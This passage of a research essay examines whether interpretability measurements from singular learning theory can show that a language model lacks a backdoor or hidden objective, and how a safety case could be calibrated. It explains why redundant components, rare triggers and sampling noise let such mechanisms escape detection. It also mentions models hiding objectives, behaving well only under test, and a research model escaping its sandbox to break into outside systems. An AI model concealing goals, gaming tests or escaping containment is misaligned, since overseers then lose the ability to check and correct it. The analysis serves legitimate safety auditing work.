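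The SGLD estimates also had a correlation of 0.50 with the quartic coefficient. Ji and colleagues infer that when a sampler leaves the local region, its estimates mainly reflect how the loss rises beyond its quadratic part, a trend that components share.

### Other independent criticism

The count's failure to level off fits Dmitry Vaintrob's objection, in *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, that exact degeneracy is fragile. A loss of u⁴ has an LLC of 1/4, but adding even 0.0001 · u² raises the exact value to 1/2, and the difference becomes visible only at tolerances around a hundred-millionth. Vaintrob argues that real networks are full of such small imperfections, and that the limit in Watanabe's theorems may need far more data than anyone will have. He still admires the experiments from Timaeus, including the work on susceptibilities. He thinks they measure real statistical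 properties of networks, and that these properties are useful independently of the theory of singularities.

In *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes*, Cai (2026) studies networks that are still training and may not be at a minimum. If the loss has a slope g and no curvature, the usual estimate is −(nβ)² · g²/γ. At the 2024 settings, a slope of 0.1 gives −0.045, which cancels most of the 0.07 that a direction of curvature 1 contributes. Because the estimate depends on the spring strength γ, Cai treats γ as part of what is being measured.

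Cai's alternative uses the variance of the loss across the draws, so it doesn't require subtracting the loss at the current weights. Random differences between batches of data inflate this variance. At one point in the training of small image classifiers, these differences accounted for 77.5% of the variance. Removing them revealed a dip and recovery that the raw variance had hidden. Susceptibilities are covariances of losses, so these differences could distort them too if both losses come from the same batch.

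Two other teams tested the LLC on small networks during training. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (Cullen, Estan-Ruiz et al., 2026) studied networks that first memorise examples of modular arithmetic and much later learn the general rule. LLC estimates tracked the onset of generalisation, which supports the method. But estimates for the same model varied by orders of magnitude depending on the spring strength and step size.

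*Dead-Direction Signatures* (2026) compares the LLC with measures that need less compute, before and after a sudden change in training on each of two tasks. These measures clearly separated the two periods on both tasks. The LLC did so on one task, but the difference on the other was only marginally significant (p ≈ 0.05). Each LLC estimate took the equivalent of 4,400 forward and backward passes, while the least compute-intensive alternative needed a single forward pass.

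The developers acknowledge some of these problems. Urdshals and colleagues list the estimator's sensitivity to nβ as a limitation and note that their estimates were only in the hundreds for models with up to billions of parameters. Timaeus does not appear to have replied publicly to the UCLA study as of early December 2026.

### Consequences for the earlier results

The UCLA study weakens the interpretation of a head's curve as a record of what that head has learned. For instance, in the small transformer studied in 2024, the coefficients of the multigram heads in layer 0 could have fallen partly because layer 1 was changing. The study does not overturn the 2024 results, because those relied on differences between heads' curves, which a shared trend cannot produce. Ablation and path patching also confirmed the most important results.

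The 2024 draws may not have been local either. At an nβ of 30, an estimate of 3 means that the draws raised the loss by 0.1 on average, the most that Ji and colleagues allow. The heads' estimates were on a scale of up to 100, so many of the draws probably raised the loss by more than that.

All the UCLA results come from one training run of one model, on one artificial task that it learned gradually and incompletely. A skill that appears suddenly might have a clearer effect on the loss. Zero ablation is also an imperfect standard, as the eight redundant heads illustrate, so a low correlation with it doesn't necessarily mean that the geometric measures are wrong.

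The evidence for susceptibilities is indirect. They use the same kind of draws, and Gordon and colleagues' Pythia experiments used a spring strength of 300. A weight held only by that spring would move by about 0.06, which is two or three times the usual size of a weight in Pythia-1B. Their runs may have been too short for weights to move that far, and they used RMSProp-SGLD. Susceptibilities have also correctly predicted the effects of retraining, so draws that leave the local region might still be useful. To settle this, someone would need to run a test like the UCLA one with susceptibilities instead of the LLC, and record how much the draws change the model's predictions.

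## Whether a reading near zero shows that structure is absent

Suppose an auditor worries that a language model contains a mechanism that makes it misbehave whenever a certain phrase appears. The auditor measures the model's components, gets values close to zero and concludes that the model has no such mechanism. Spelled out, the argument has five premises:

1. The mechanism, if it exists, lies in the components that the auditor measured.
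2. The data behind the measurement set the mechanism going.
3. A mechanism that is running gives its components a coefficient or susceptibility different from zero.
4. The estimates are accurate enough to show the difference.
5. The estimates showed no difference from zero.

The conclusion follows if all five premises are true. But they have to hold for every form the mechanism could take, which makes absence harder to show than presence. One clear response in one component can be enough to show that some structure exists.

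### Two weights that can stand in for each other

Measuring one component at a time fails most completely when a network does the same job twice. Take a model with two weights, a and b, and the output

1 − (1 − a)(1 − b)

This is the same function as a + b − ab, the example from Ji and colleagues. The target output is 1, and training has brought both weights to 1. The output stays at 1 as long as either weight is 1, and it falls to 0 if both are 0.

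Each weight alone therefore has a weight-refined LLC of exactly 0. The susceptibility of a is also zero, because its excess loss φ is zero in every draw and φ multiplies both terms of the estimator. This holds for every token and dataset, so a better probe would not help. Ablating a alone would also show no effect.

When both weights vary, with u = a − 1 and v = b − 1, the squared error of the output is u²v². The loss is below t when |uv| < √t, which gives a cross-shaped region along the two axes. Apart from a logarithmic factor, the area of this region shrinks in proportion to √t, so the pair has a coefficient of 1/2. Removing both weights changes the output from 1 to 0.

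The two zeros are correct, since neither weight matters while the other is in place, but they don't show that the pair does nothing. Such zeros arise only when one part makes the other superfluous. Two weights that matter only through their sum or product also share work, but each keeps a coefficient of 1/2.

Backups of some kind are common in language models. Baker and colleagues cite several studies of self-repair, in which later layers make up for an ablated component. The eight first-layer heads of Pythia-1B are another example, and also the best argument for measuring components one at a time. At step 32,000, ablating them individually had almost no effect in total, but their separate LLC estimates still added up to 1.84. A likely reason is that a backup can replace the output that ablation removes, but can't always undo the wrong information that a head writes into the running record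 when its weights are randomly changed. The exact zeros of the toy model require a later step that cancels whatever the component does.

An auditor would therefore not have found zeros for these heads, but the readings would not have distinguished them from other heads either. At the same checkpoint, half the Fisher trace was between 0.014 and 0.036 for the eight heads, and between 0.014 and 0.023 for five heads that Ji and colleagues drew at random from outside the circuit. If heads with no known role have much the same values as heads that together matter a great deal, the auditor cannot single out a "near zero" group.

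### Measuring groups instead

Measuring components together could find structure that separate measurements miss, since the pair in the toy model has a coefficient of 1/2. Pythia-1B has 144 components, which form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 triples. If measuring a group costs as much as measuring a head did for Baker and colleagues, about $5 to $13, all the pairs would cost roughly $50,000 to $130,000 and all the triples $2.5 million to $6.3 million.

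A developer could do that, but the known redundant group in this model has eight members, and 144 components form about 3.8 trillion groups of eight, too many to test one by one. An auditor could begin by testing all the heads of each layer together. That makes only 16 groups, one of which is the known redundant group. This approach would miss redundancy between heads in different layers, or between a head and a multilayer perceptron.

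Even for the right group, the estimate can be tiny. At the 2024 settings (nβ = 30, γ = 200), the spring lets each weight of the toy pair stray about 0.07 from its trained value. The average of u²v² is then about 1/200², or 0.000025. Multiplying by nβ gives an estimate of 0.00075, but the pair's exact coefficient is 1/2. With the same spring, nβ would have to be around 160,000 for the estimate to reach half the exact value. Ablating both weights at once shows the dependence without any sampling.

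Ji and colleagues also proved that when the loss is quadratic, a group's estimate can't exceed the sum of its members' estimates. In the toy model, the pair's coefficient exceeds the sum (1/2 versus 0) because the loss has no quadratic part. In a real group of components, overlapping constraints may lower the joint estimate relative to the sum, while components that back each other up, as in the toy model, may raise it. A joint estimate close to the sum could therefore mean that the members are independent or that the two effects roughly cancel.

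Even without a backup, freezing the rest of the network can make a component look less constrained than it is. In another of their examples, the loss is (y + x²)², where x and y belong to different components. The pair has a coefficient of 1/2. With y frozen at 0, the loss becomes x⁴, so x has a coefficient of 1/4 and the loss has no curvature at the trained point. At the 2024 settings, the estimated coefficient for x would be about 0.002.

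### Data that never trigger the behaviour

If a weight c affects the output only when the text contains a particular phrase, then the loss on text without the phrase does not depend on c. The exact coefficient of c on such text is 0, and so is any accurate estimate, however large c's effect would be if the phrase appeared. A model without this mechanism would give the same measurement, even with more draws or a better sampler.

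This is the same problem as the automaton's unused rule, except that nobody can list all the possible inputs to a language model. Random sampling is a poor substitute for such a list when triggers are rare. Suppose one text in 10,000 contains the trigger phrase. Baker and colleagues used 160 texts from each dataset for their per-token measurements, and a sample of that size has a 98% chance of containing no trigger. Gordon and colleagues used a much larger sample of 780,000 tokens, which would contain about 78 examples of a pattern that occurs once in 10,000 tokens, enough to form a cluster under their rules. It would contain only about 8 examples of a pattern that occurs once in 100,000 tokens, which is below their minimum of 20.

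A defender could answer that few components have only one job. If a head does something common as well as something rare, ordinary text will give it a clear reading, and an auditor can then study it more closely. An example from Ji and colleagues supports this up to a point. In their example, a component writes one signal that depends only on position in the text and another that depends on context. On simple artificial strings, the context signal is always zero, so replacing the component's output with its average at each position changes nothing. That kind of ablation therefore misses the component, although its coefficient is 1/2. On richer text, the same ablation reveals the context signal.

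The coefficient in this example does point to a component that an ablation misses. But it comes entirely from the position signal, and it would be 1/2 even if the context signal did not exist. The measurement on artificial strings is a reason to look further, but it isn't evidence of what further study would find.

Attackers sometimes create rare triggers deliberately. *NeuronInspect* (Huang, Alzantot and Srivastava, 2019) describes backdoors, which make a network behave abnormally when an input contains a specific trigger. Methods for detecting backdoors partly answer the objection that an auditor must already know the trigger. *Scalable Backdoor Detection in Neural Networks* (2020) sorts these methods into three families. Some look for neurons that fire abnormally on clean inputs, some train a classifier to tell compromised models from clean ones, and some use optimisation to reconstruct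 the trigger.

A reconstructed trigger would give the auditor the data needed to compute refined coefficients. *Scalable Backdoor Detection in Neural Networks* describes a method that reconstructs the trigger without advance information about it, but the method is for image classifiers whose trigger is a patch added to the picture. A language model's trigger could be any phrase, or a circumstance such as an apparent date, so there are far more possibilities to search. Huang and colleagues avoid reconstruction by comparing heatmaps that explain a network's outputs, because these heatmaps look different for clean and backdoored networks. The shape of the loss might also differ between the two, but nobody appears to have published a test of learning coefficients or susceptibilities on backdoored models.

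### Mechanisms that run without a response

Even if the auditor has triggering data and the mechanism has no backup, the response can be near zero. In Baker and colleagues' magnetic analogy, a susceptibility of zero means that the system is "insensitive or already saturated". If all the spins in a magnet already point the same way, a stronger field can't align them any further.

A confident prediction saturates in much the same way. Suppose a weight sets the log-odds between two possible next tokens, and let p be the predicted probability of the more likely token. The curvature of the loss in that weight is p(1 − p), which approaches zero as p approaches 1.

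| Probability of the favoured token | Curvature |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 |
| 99% | 0.0099 |
| 99.99% | 0.0001 |

A mechanism that makes the model almost certain of its predictions leaves the loss flatter around the trained weights than one that works half the time. Consistent with this, the transformer trained on grids of filled sites responded less and less to changes in density, with responses falling towards zero, as it got better at completing paths. An auditor might therefore find a well-learned mechanism harder to detect than a half-learned one.

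A susceptibility of zero means an average response rather than no response, so an auditor should not expect to find missing structure by searching for per-token values near zero. A dataset that resembles the training data also gives values near zero, whatever the model contains.

If the exact weight-refined LLC is 0 on some set of inputs, then small changes to the component alone don't change the loss on those inputs. But with only an estimate, we may not be able to distinguish this zero from a small positive contribution.

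### A trigger that occurs once in 10,000 inputs

A direction in a component's weights might have curvature 10 on inputs containing the trigger and no effect on any others. The loss is an average over inputs, so its curvature in that direction is 10 times the share of inputs that contain the trigger. With nβ = 30 and γ = 200, the formula for a quadratic loss gives the following estimates.

| Inputs that contain the trigger | Curvature of the average loss | Exact coefficient | Estimate |
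|---|---|---|---|
| All | 10 | 1/2 | 0.30 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.1 | 1/2 | 0.007 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.001 | 1/2 | 0.000075 |
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The exact coefficient separates the last two rows completely. The estimates differ by less than one ten-thousandth.

Such a difference is too small to detect above sampling noise. Suppose a head has a total estimate of 50, made up of directions that contribute 0.30 each. The loss varies from draw to draw, and even 800 independent draws would leave a standard error of about 0.2. The rare mechanism would need roughly 2,600 directions like the one in the table to shift the total by one standard error. Real SGLD draws are not independent, so it would need even more.

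These settings are far from the ones in the theory. Raising nβ from 30 to 300,000, about the value Watanabe's theorem suggests for this model, brings the estimate for the rare direction back to 0.30. But the step size would have to shrink by a factor of several thousand to keep the chain stable in directions of curvature 100. The chain would then need around 30,000 steps just to settle in the rare direction, compared with the 200 steps in a 2024 chain. The higher nβ would also increase the contributions of thousands of other shallow directions, which would increase the random error.

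Probing with triggering data takes much less computation, since it gives the 0.30 in the first row at the ordinary settings. An auditor who knows the trigger can therefore solve the problem by refining the data, at least to the extent that the trained weights are near a minimum for the triggering data. The calculation shows that an auditor who doesn't know the trigger can learn little from ordinary text.

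A susceptibility can be near zero even when the probe is a triggering token, because the component's excess loss φ still comes from the training data. The trigger is rare there, so φ hardly changes when the weights move in the rare direction. In the example, with a single set of draws, the susceptibility to a triggering token is about −0.0000001. It would be about 800 times as large if half of the training inputs contained the trigger. Dividing by the component's spread across tokens, as later studies do, restores the contrast only if the component does little else. A researcher who knows the trigger could instead define φ with the loss on triggering data, but the published measurements of heads don't do this.

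### Which way the theory of modes points

The theory of modes predicts that a model without structure for a pattern will have almost no response to it. If that is right, a clear response is evidence of structure. Researchers use susceptibilities this way when they look for circuits.

The absence argument depends on the converse, that no response means no structure. The theory does not imply this, and the redundant pair is a counterexample. Since φ is zero in every draw of a, component a does not respond to any mode of any dataset, although a and b together produce the whole output. Zero response would prove absence only under extra assumptions that exclude such cases, and nobody knows whether trained transformers satisfy them.

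There is some evidence that a reading near zero means structure is absent. Responses to induction patterns grew as the induction circuit formed, and they nearly vanished in models where Wang and Murfet had suppressed it. But this was a favourable case, because induction patterns are common and the researchers knew which tokens to look at. Even so, the axis that reveals the circuit accounts for only 0.39% of the variance in the induction heads' layer.

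A reading near zero can also mean that responses cancelled, because researchers can measure only a weighted sum of a component's responses to many modes. If a token involves two modes equally, and a component's responses to them are +0.3 and −0.3, the sum is zero even though the component responds to both.

Some such cancellations are unavoidable when there are more patterns than components, because the step from patterns to component responses is a linear map. Gordon and colleagues found 510 clusters with 32 components. If each cluster reflects its own pattern, at least 478 independent combinations of the patterns, with suitable positive and negative weights, produce no response in any of the 32 components. This would be true even if the model had learned all 510 patterns perfectly. Each pattern alone can still produce a clear response, so this doesn't make the method useless. But a shift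 in the data can leave every component's reading at zero without indicating a gap in what the model has learned.

The theory suggests a more modest way to look for missing structure. If a model has no structure for the difference between two kinds of text, tokens that differ only in that respect should have the same susceptibilities in every component. An auditor could compare matched examples, such as the same phrase in a suspicious context and in a harmless one. Finding no difference could mean that no mechanism separates them, but it could also result from a redundant mechanism, a cancelled response or too few draws. The test is therefore better at ruling out a strong, simple mechanism than at ruling out every mechanism.

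### Three claims of different strength

Whether a reading near zero supports an auditor's conclusion depends on how strong the conclusion is. The auditor might conclude that the structure exists nowhere in the model, that a given component has no part in it, or that there is less of it than at another checkpoint.

Neither refined coefficients nor susceptibilities can support the claim that a structure is absent from the entire model. That claim would require suitable data for every possible trigger and measurements of every group of components that might jointly implement the structure. Measuring the whole model would cover all the groups, but the result would never be near zero because it would include everything else the model has learned, and a rare mechanism would be a tiny part of that total. The claim is defensible only in a system like the automata, where researchers can list all the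 inputs and rules, and there they can check for the structure by reading the rules.

The claim about a single component is more promising, provided that it names the inputs. When the loss is the divergence from the trained model's predictions, an exact coefficient of 0 means that the predictions on those inputs stay the same throughout some small region of the component's weights. The functions inside a model like Pythia are analytic, so their values in any small region determine their values everywhere. No change to the component's weights, including setting them to zero, can therefore affect the predictions on those inputs. This makes an exact zero as conclusive as any possible test of that component by itself, but it doesn't cover other inputs or the component's role as a backup.

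Real estimates are never exactly zero, and a small positive value proves much less than zero would. Because the divergence can't be negative, a low average limits how often it can be high. If the average over the draws is 0.001, at most one draw in 100 can have a divergence of 0.1 or more. An auditor can then say that weight changes of this size, in this component alone, rarely alter the predictions much on these inputs. This is useful evidence of robustness, but it doesn't show whether the component has a function. Ji and colleagues moved the weights of 33 components by about a tenth of their usual size. In a typical case, the largest divergence among 256 draws was only 0.0011, although 26 of the 33 components belonged to the circuit that the model uses for brackets.

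Ablation supports the single-component claim more directly than loss geometry does. If removing a component changes nothing on a set of inputs, the model doesn't need that component on those inputs, and the test takes only two forward runs per batch. Loss geometry adds evidence when a component's effects cancel under ablation or when averaging the output hides them. Using both is better than using either alone, but both can fail when components are redundant.

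Comparing a component with itself at another checkpoint, using the same data and settings, should cancel some of the estimator's errors, because they should be similar both times. But a lower coefficient at the later checkpoint may only mean that the component has a simpler version of the same mechanism. Wang and colleagues observed that heads in the small transformer first specialise rapidly, while their coefficients rise, and then go through a period of refinement in which the coefficients fall. They compare this to the pruning of synapses in a developing brain. They also cite work by Achille and colleagues on vision networks, which found that the information in the weights declines during training without any loss of performance.

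A reading can fall while structure forms. In Pythia-1B, the Fisher trace of every component fell over most of training, by a median factor of 9.4, while the model got better at closing brackets. Many components had higher values before training, when their weights were random, than at the end, so a network that has learned nothing does not have readings of zero.

Even the direction of a change can depend on the unit of measurement. For one of the multilayer perceptrons that update the model's record of open brackets, half the Fisher trace fell from 2.80 to 0.51 over training when Ji and colleagues measured weight changes relative to the size of the final weights. It rose from 0.13 to 0.51 when they measured changes relative to the size of the weights at each checkpoint. Both units are valid, but the results differ because the weights grew during training, so a change of fixed size was a larger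 disturbance at the start than at the end.

The eight redundant heads provide a direct comparison between the estimate for a group and the effect of removing it.

| Training step | Joint LLC estimate of the eight heads | Loss of preference for the correct bracket when all eight are ablated |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 1.07 | 1.38 |
| 32,000 | 1.80 | 2.80 |
| 143,000 | 3.90 | 1.56 |

The estimate and the effect of removing the heads both rose between the first two checkpoints. Between the last two, the estimate more than doubled while the effect of removing the heads fell by almost half. An auditor who used the estimate to judge whether the model had come to rely less on these heads would have got the wrong answer. The exact coefficient could also mislead the auditor, because it stays constant while a mechanism grows along directions that the data already constrain.

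One component can also lose structure while the model keeps just as much, because another component can take over its role. In an easier version of the bracket task, with two types of bracket, ablating one head in layer 7 at step 1,000 lowered the model's preference for the correct bracket by 0.28, so the head was helping. By step 32,000, ablating the same head raised the preference by 0.24. Another head in the layer slightly hindered the model at step 1,000 but contributed 0.22 to the preference by the end of training.

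A comparison between checkpoints supports the narrower claim that, on the chosen data and in the chosen units, the loss constrains this component's weights less than it did before. To conclude that the component has less of the structure, a researcher also needs a reference case where other evidence shows that the structure is present. For the models with suppressed induction, the reference was ordinary models trained on the same text, which did form induction heads. Attention scores confirmed the difference. An auditor comparing two checkpoints of an unfamiliar model has no such reference if they don't know whether either checkpoint contains the mechanism.

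## What a safety case would need from these measurements

A safety case is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, trace the practice to older safety-critical industries. The writer starts with an overall claim, for instance that employees can use a new model in their daily work without serious harm, then splits it into narrower claims and gives evidence for each. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) recommends safety cases as one way for AI developers to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or deploy.

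One of the narrower claims may be that the model lacks a certain mechanism. A coefficient or susceptibility near zero is weak evidence for this. A safety case can still include it, but only if the people who rely on the case know how weak it is.

### How OpenAI uses safety cases

OpenAI published early guidelines, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, on 28 September 2026. They cover reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a high score. OpenAI wants structured safety documentation before it continues any such run on its most advanced models. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star", because each new level of capability makes a model's behaviour more complex and makes it harder to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

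*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report by 卜, describes the procedure. The documentation has to cover alignment training, containment and live monitoring. Someone from another team then looks for flaws in the argument, estimates the risk separately, and writes a dissent that the training team has to answer. The senior reviewers include the head of safety and the chief scientist, and each can veto the run. If anyone later finds a problem that could invalidate the case, a plan to pause all affected runs takes effect.

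In November, OpenAI described the whole path from training to release in *Managing frontier AI risk*. The document lists four kinds of safeguard: aligning the model, confining it to a sandbox, blocking dangerous requests and actions, and monitoring. According to a summary in the Japanese newspaper 日本時事新聞, *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before each new stage, and OpenAI relies on different safeguards at different stages.

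During research, OpenAI relies mainly on containment and monitoring, because it does not yet trust alignment alone to prevent harm. An argument based on containment can hold even if the model has dangerous goals, as long as the sandbox works. Once employees use the model for real work, it can reach the internet, internal messages and the company's source code, so the argument has to rely more on alignment.

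In July 2026 one of OpenAI's research models escaped its sandbox during a cybersecurity evaluation and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The following month OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it gathered "more evidence of alignment", according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*.

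### Where a claim of absence enters

A hidden objective is a goal that a model acquired in training and conceals from the people overseeing it. Here is an invented example of a safety case for letting employees use a model.

1. In tests that resemble office work, the model does what employees ask.
2. It has no learned hidden objective that would make it act differently elsewhere.
3. It will therefore behave in much the same way in situations that the tests did not cover.
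4. If it does not, monitoring will catch the problem before it causes serious harm.

The second claim is that something is absent. The evidence of alignment that 日本時事新聞 reports for this stage is behavioural. OpenAI tests for particular failures, such as getting around security restrictions, and replays records of real programming work to see how the new model behaves. But a model with a hidden objective might recognise a test and behave well until the test ends. OpenAI takes this possibility seriously, since the September guidelines ask researchers to track whether models adjust their behaviour when they notice a test.

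*Safety Cases*, an undated web page, describes two other kinds of argument that could support the second claim. An "understanding" case would rest on an analysis of the finished model that is good enough to certify that it only produces safe outputs. Progress in interpretability might eventually make this possible. An "incentives" case would rest on evidence from the training process that the model pursues the intended goal. Refined coefficients and susceptibilities could contribute to either case, because they relate a model's components to its training data. However, redundant components, missing triggers and sampling noise can all produce a low reading in a model that does have the objective.

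### Why Timaeus expects internal structure to matter

*You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) starts from the fact that networks can perform equally well on the training data and still compute their answers in different ways. Such networks may act differently on new inputs. For example, some of the small models that Wang and Murfet trained on parentheses counted them and others checked the nesting, and both methods fit the training examples equally well. For a widely used, general-purpose model, nobody can test every situation in which such a difference might show.

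Developers align models by fine-tuning them on selected examples or training them on human preferences. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues describe these methods as indirect ways of changing the data a model learns from. Hoogland writes in *SLT for AI Safety* that, as of 2025, methods for aligning models and methods for making them more capable differed mainly in the choice of training data. If data shape a model's internal structure, and that structure determines how the model generalises, a developer who understood both links could predict behaviour that nobody had tested.

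Singular learning theory also suggests that a model could learn misaligned behaviour even from data that specify the right behaviour perfectly. While data are scarce, a Bayesian learner favours a simpler, slightly less accurate solution, which may be misaligned. If the aligned solution has a loss lower by 0.001 and a λ higher by 10, the learner switches to it only after about 117,000 samples, and a developer may stop training before that.

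Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues cite work by Carroll and colleagues as evidence that ordinary training can follow the same order. In that work, transformers learning small regression problems first approached a simple solution and later moved to a more complex one, which supports the predicted order. But the simple solution generalised and the complex one relied on memorising, so the result is not evidence that simple solutions tend to be the dangerous ones.

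The paper also answers two objections. The first is that trial and error will continue to be enough. The paper responds with the history of steam engines. Engineers built the early ones by tinkering, but as pressures and temperatures rose, fatal accidents led governments to investigate, and safety came to depend on thermodynamics. Hoogland (2025) draws the same comparison in a talk, *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*. The second objection is that nobody will ever understand networks well enough. The paper cites recent progress in interpretability but grants that the understanding that safety requires may be out of reach.

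This is a good argument for studying internal structure, but it does not show that any existing measurement reveals that structure reliably. The paper quotes Watanabe's warning that, because the role of each parameter in a singular model is not unique, checking the parameters cannot establish whether the model learned what its designer intended. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues use the quotation to argue against relying on performance alone, but it applies equally to certifying a model from its weights.

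They also call reinforcement learning a challenge, because a model that acts in the world influences the data it learns from, while most of the theory assumes a fixed source of data. OpenAI's guidelines are about reinforcement learning.

Simon and colleagues argue more broadly that theory would help with safety, since a technology is hard to regulate if nobody can describe it clearly. But the theory they see emerging favours accurate predictions of average behaviour over guarantees about the worst case. The claim that a model has no hidden objective is about the worst case, because a single rare trigger is enough to make it false.

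### Two kinds of sceptic

Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, argues in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025) that neither examining a model's internals nor testing its behaviour is likely to show with high reliability that an advanced system is not deceptive. Interpretability tools make errors that are hard to measure, and a failure to find deception may mean that the tools missed it. He still considers interpretability worth having as one of several layers of defence.

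Most of Nanda's examples come from methods that study a network's internal activity, such as sparse autoencoders, but the objection also applies to measurements based on singular learning theory. Because these measurements rest on a mathematical theory, they might come with guarantees that other tools lack. Such guarantees exist for finite automata, but no comparable theorem covers language models.

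In *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* (2023), the AI safety researcher Joar Skalse argues that the theory does not explain why neural networks generalise well. The theory implies that a Bayesian learner favours solutions with a low learning coefficient. How the network turns weights into functions determines whether those solutions are also simple in the ordinary sense, and so likely to be right about new data. One could design a model in which the most degenerate weights compute something absurd, so an explanation of generalisation would have to show that real networks are not like that.

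In *Simple versus Short* (2024), Daniel Murfet, one of the researchers behind susceptibilities, pointed out that the learning coefficient measures more than a program's length. In noisy Turing machines, it can also favour programs that correct their own errors. This makes the theory's notion of simplicity more precise, but also confirms that it differs from the everyday one. It is still unclear which functions have low coefficients in a large transformer.

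Skalse's criticism weakens predictions about which solution training will reach more than it weakens the use of coefficients as measurements. Like a thermometer, a coefficient can be useful before there is a theory to explain it, provided that someone has checked it against known cases. *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* notes that with a finite amount of data, the theory's approximation errors could be very large, perhaps even exponential in something like the number of parameters. We therefore need experiments to justify trusting a low reading.

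### Checking the measurements on planted objectives

A 2025 Anthropic experiment could serve as a template. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a language model to exploit the supposed biases of reward models and to conceal this. Four teams who did not know the objective then investigated the model. Three found it using sparse autoencoders, behavioural tests and searches of the training data. The fourth team, which could only send the model questions, did not find it.

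The experiment shows that skilled people with good access can find one planted objective, but it does not provide the error rates that a safety case needs. All four teams examined the same model, so the experiment did not measure how often they would raise a false alarm about a harmless one. Three successes also give little information about how often such teams would miss a planted objective. Even if they had been independent trials on three different models, the miss rate could still be as high as 63%, at 95% confidence.

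Neither the published Timaeus experiments nor the UCLA study measured a model with a planted objective. In their experiment with added curly brackets, Wang and Murfet planted a structure, but it was a common one and they knew where to look for it. LOGML's *Singular learning theory for LLM interpretability and alignment* proposes a project that would come somewhat closer by fine-tuning models with different safety techniques, tracking their LLCs, and testing whether behaviours such as refusing a request correspond to particular patterns of susceptibility. The project has no results, and it concerns safety training rather than concealed goals.

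A proper calibration could go as follows.

1. Make many copies of one model. Train half of them to have a hidden objective, and give the other half the same amount of training on harmless material.
2. Vary the objectives. Some should depend on common triggers and some on rare ones, and some should be spread over components that can replace each other.
3. Confirm with the known trigger that each planted objective works, and discard the copies in which it did not take hold.
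4. Give the models to a separate team under code numbers, without the triggers. The team must fix its data, its sampler settings and its rule for calling a model "clean" before it sees any of them.
5. Compare the team's verdicts with the truth and publish both error rates, along with the results of ablation and behavioural tests on the same models.

The extra training in the first step is essential because any fine-tuning changes the weights. If only the planted models were fine-tuned, a team could get a perfect score just by detecting fine-tuning. The second step determines how far the results apply. A published miss rate holds only for objectives like the planted ones, and a goal that arose on its own over a long training run might look quite different.

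The team also needs many models. If it examines 30 models with planted objectives and misses nine, the observed miss rate is 30%, but the true rate could plausibly be from about 15% to 49%. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 5%, it would have to examine 59 such models without missing one. Measuring those and 59 harmless models for comparison would cost around $590,000, at the roughly $5,000 per checkpoint that Baker and colleagues estimated for Pythia-1.4B.

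Results from a model of that size may not carry over to a much larger one. Gordon and colleagues found fewer clusters in the larger Pythia models, although they had surely learned more, so the miss rate may well rise with scale. A developer would have to repeat at least part of the calibration on models close in size to the one in the safety case.

Outside organisations could make the blind measurements. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as organisations that will evaluate the alignment, safeguards and monitoring of OpenAI's models on the company's premises. Goodfire specialises in interpretability. A similar arrangement could keep the people who plant the objectives separate from those who look for them, while the weights stay inside the company.

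### What a negative result would be worth

Suppose a calibration had found a miss rate of 30% and a false alarm rate of 5%, and that a developer's other evidence puts the chance of a hidden objective at 10%. These figures are invented. In 1,000 such cases, 100 models would have a hidden objective and 900 would not. The measurement would miss 30 of the 100 and correctly clear 855 of the 900. Of the 885 models with a negative result, 30 would have the objective:

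30 / 885 ≈ 3.4%

The negative result lowers the probability from 10% to 3.4%, which is useful, but few people would release a dangerous system based on it. A positive result would change the probability more, raising it to 61%, because it would occur in 70 models with the objective and 45 without.

The value of a negative result depends heavily on the miss rate.

| Miss rate | Probability of a hidden objective after a negative result |
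|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1% |
| 5% | 0.6% |
| 30% | 3.4% |
| 60% | 6.6% |
| 95% | 10% |

In the last row, the result is not evidence either way, because a model with the objective is as likely to pass as a model without it. Nobody knows which row applies to refined coefficients and susceptibilities. If a safety case cites a low reading without a miss rate, reviewers cannot tell whether the probability of the objective should fall to 1% or stay at 10%.

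Uncertainty about the miss rate makes the probability after a negative result uncertain too. If the 30% came from nine misses in 30 models, the plausible range for the miss rate is 15% to 49%, which gives a probability between about 1.7% and 5.5%. The planted objectives may also fail to represent those a model might plausibly have. Suppose a quarter of those plausible objectives are of a kind that nobody thought to plant and the measurement always misses. The overall miss rate is then 47.5%, and the probability after a negative result is 5.3%.

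Reaching very low probabilities would take a much larger experiment. Lowering the probability from 10% to 0.1% with a false alarm rate of 5% would require a miss rate below about 0.9%. Establishing that rate at 95% confidence would mean testing around 350 planted models with no misses.

### Uses that need less

Researchers investigating training problems could use these measurements sooner. 卜 reports that OpenAI's guidelines ask researchers to find the root cause of serious misbehaviour by removing parts of the training or sampling them again and seeing what changes. Susceptibilities can suggest which training examples to remove first, and the experiment will show if the suggestion is wrong. Wang, Donoway and Murfet did something similar when they traced a drop in their 9-billion-parameter reward model's performance on safety questions to a small class of training pairs and confirmed the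 cause by experiment. Comparing checkpoints can also show when a component began to change, which narrows the stretch of training that researchers have to examine.

Measurements also don't need to be very reliable to help choose what to test. The gap between the two induction heads on code led Wang and colleagues to run an ablation test they might not have tried otherwise. Someone writing a dissent could also look for components that respond strongly to data they have no known reason to respond to, and ask the training team to explain them. A misleading response would waste some of the team's time, but the developer must not use a missing response as a reason to skip a test it would otherwise have run.

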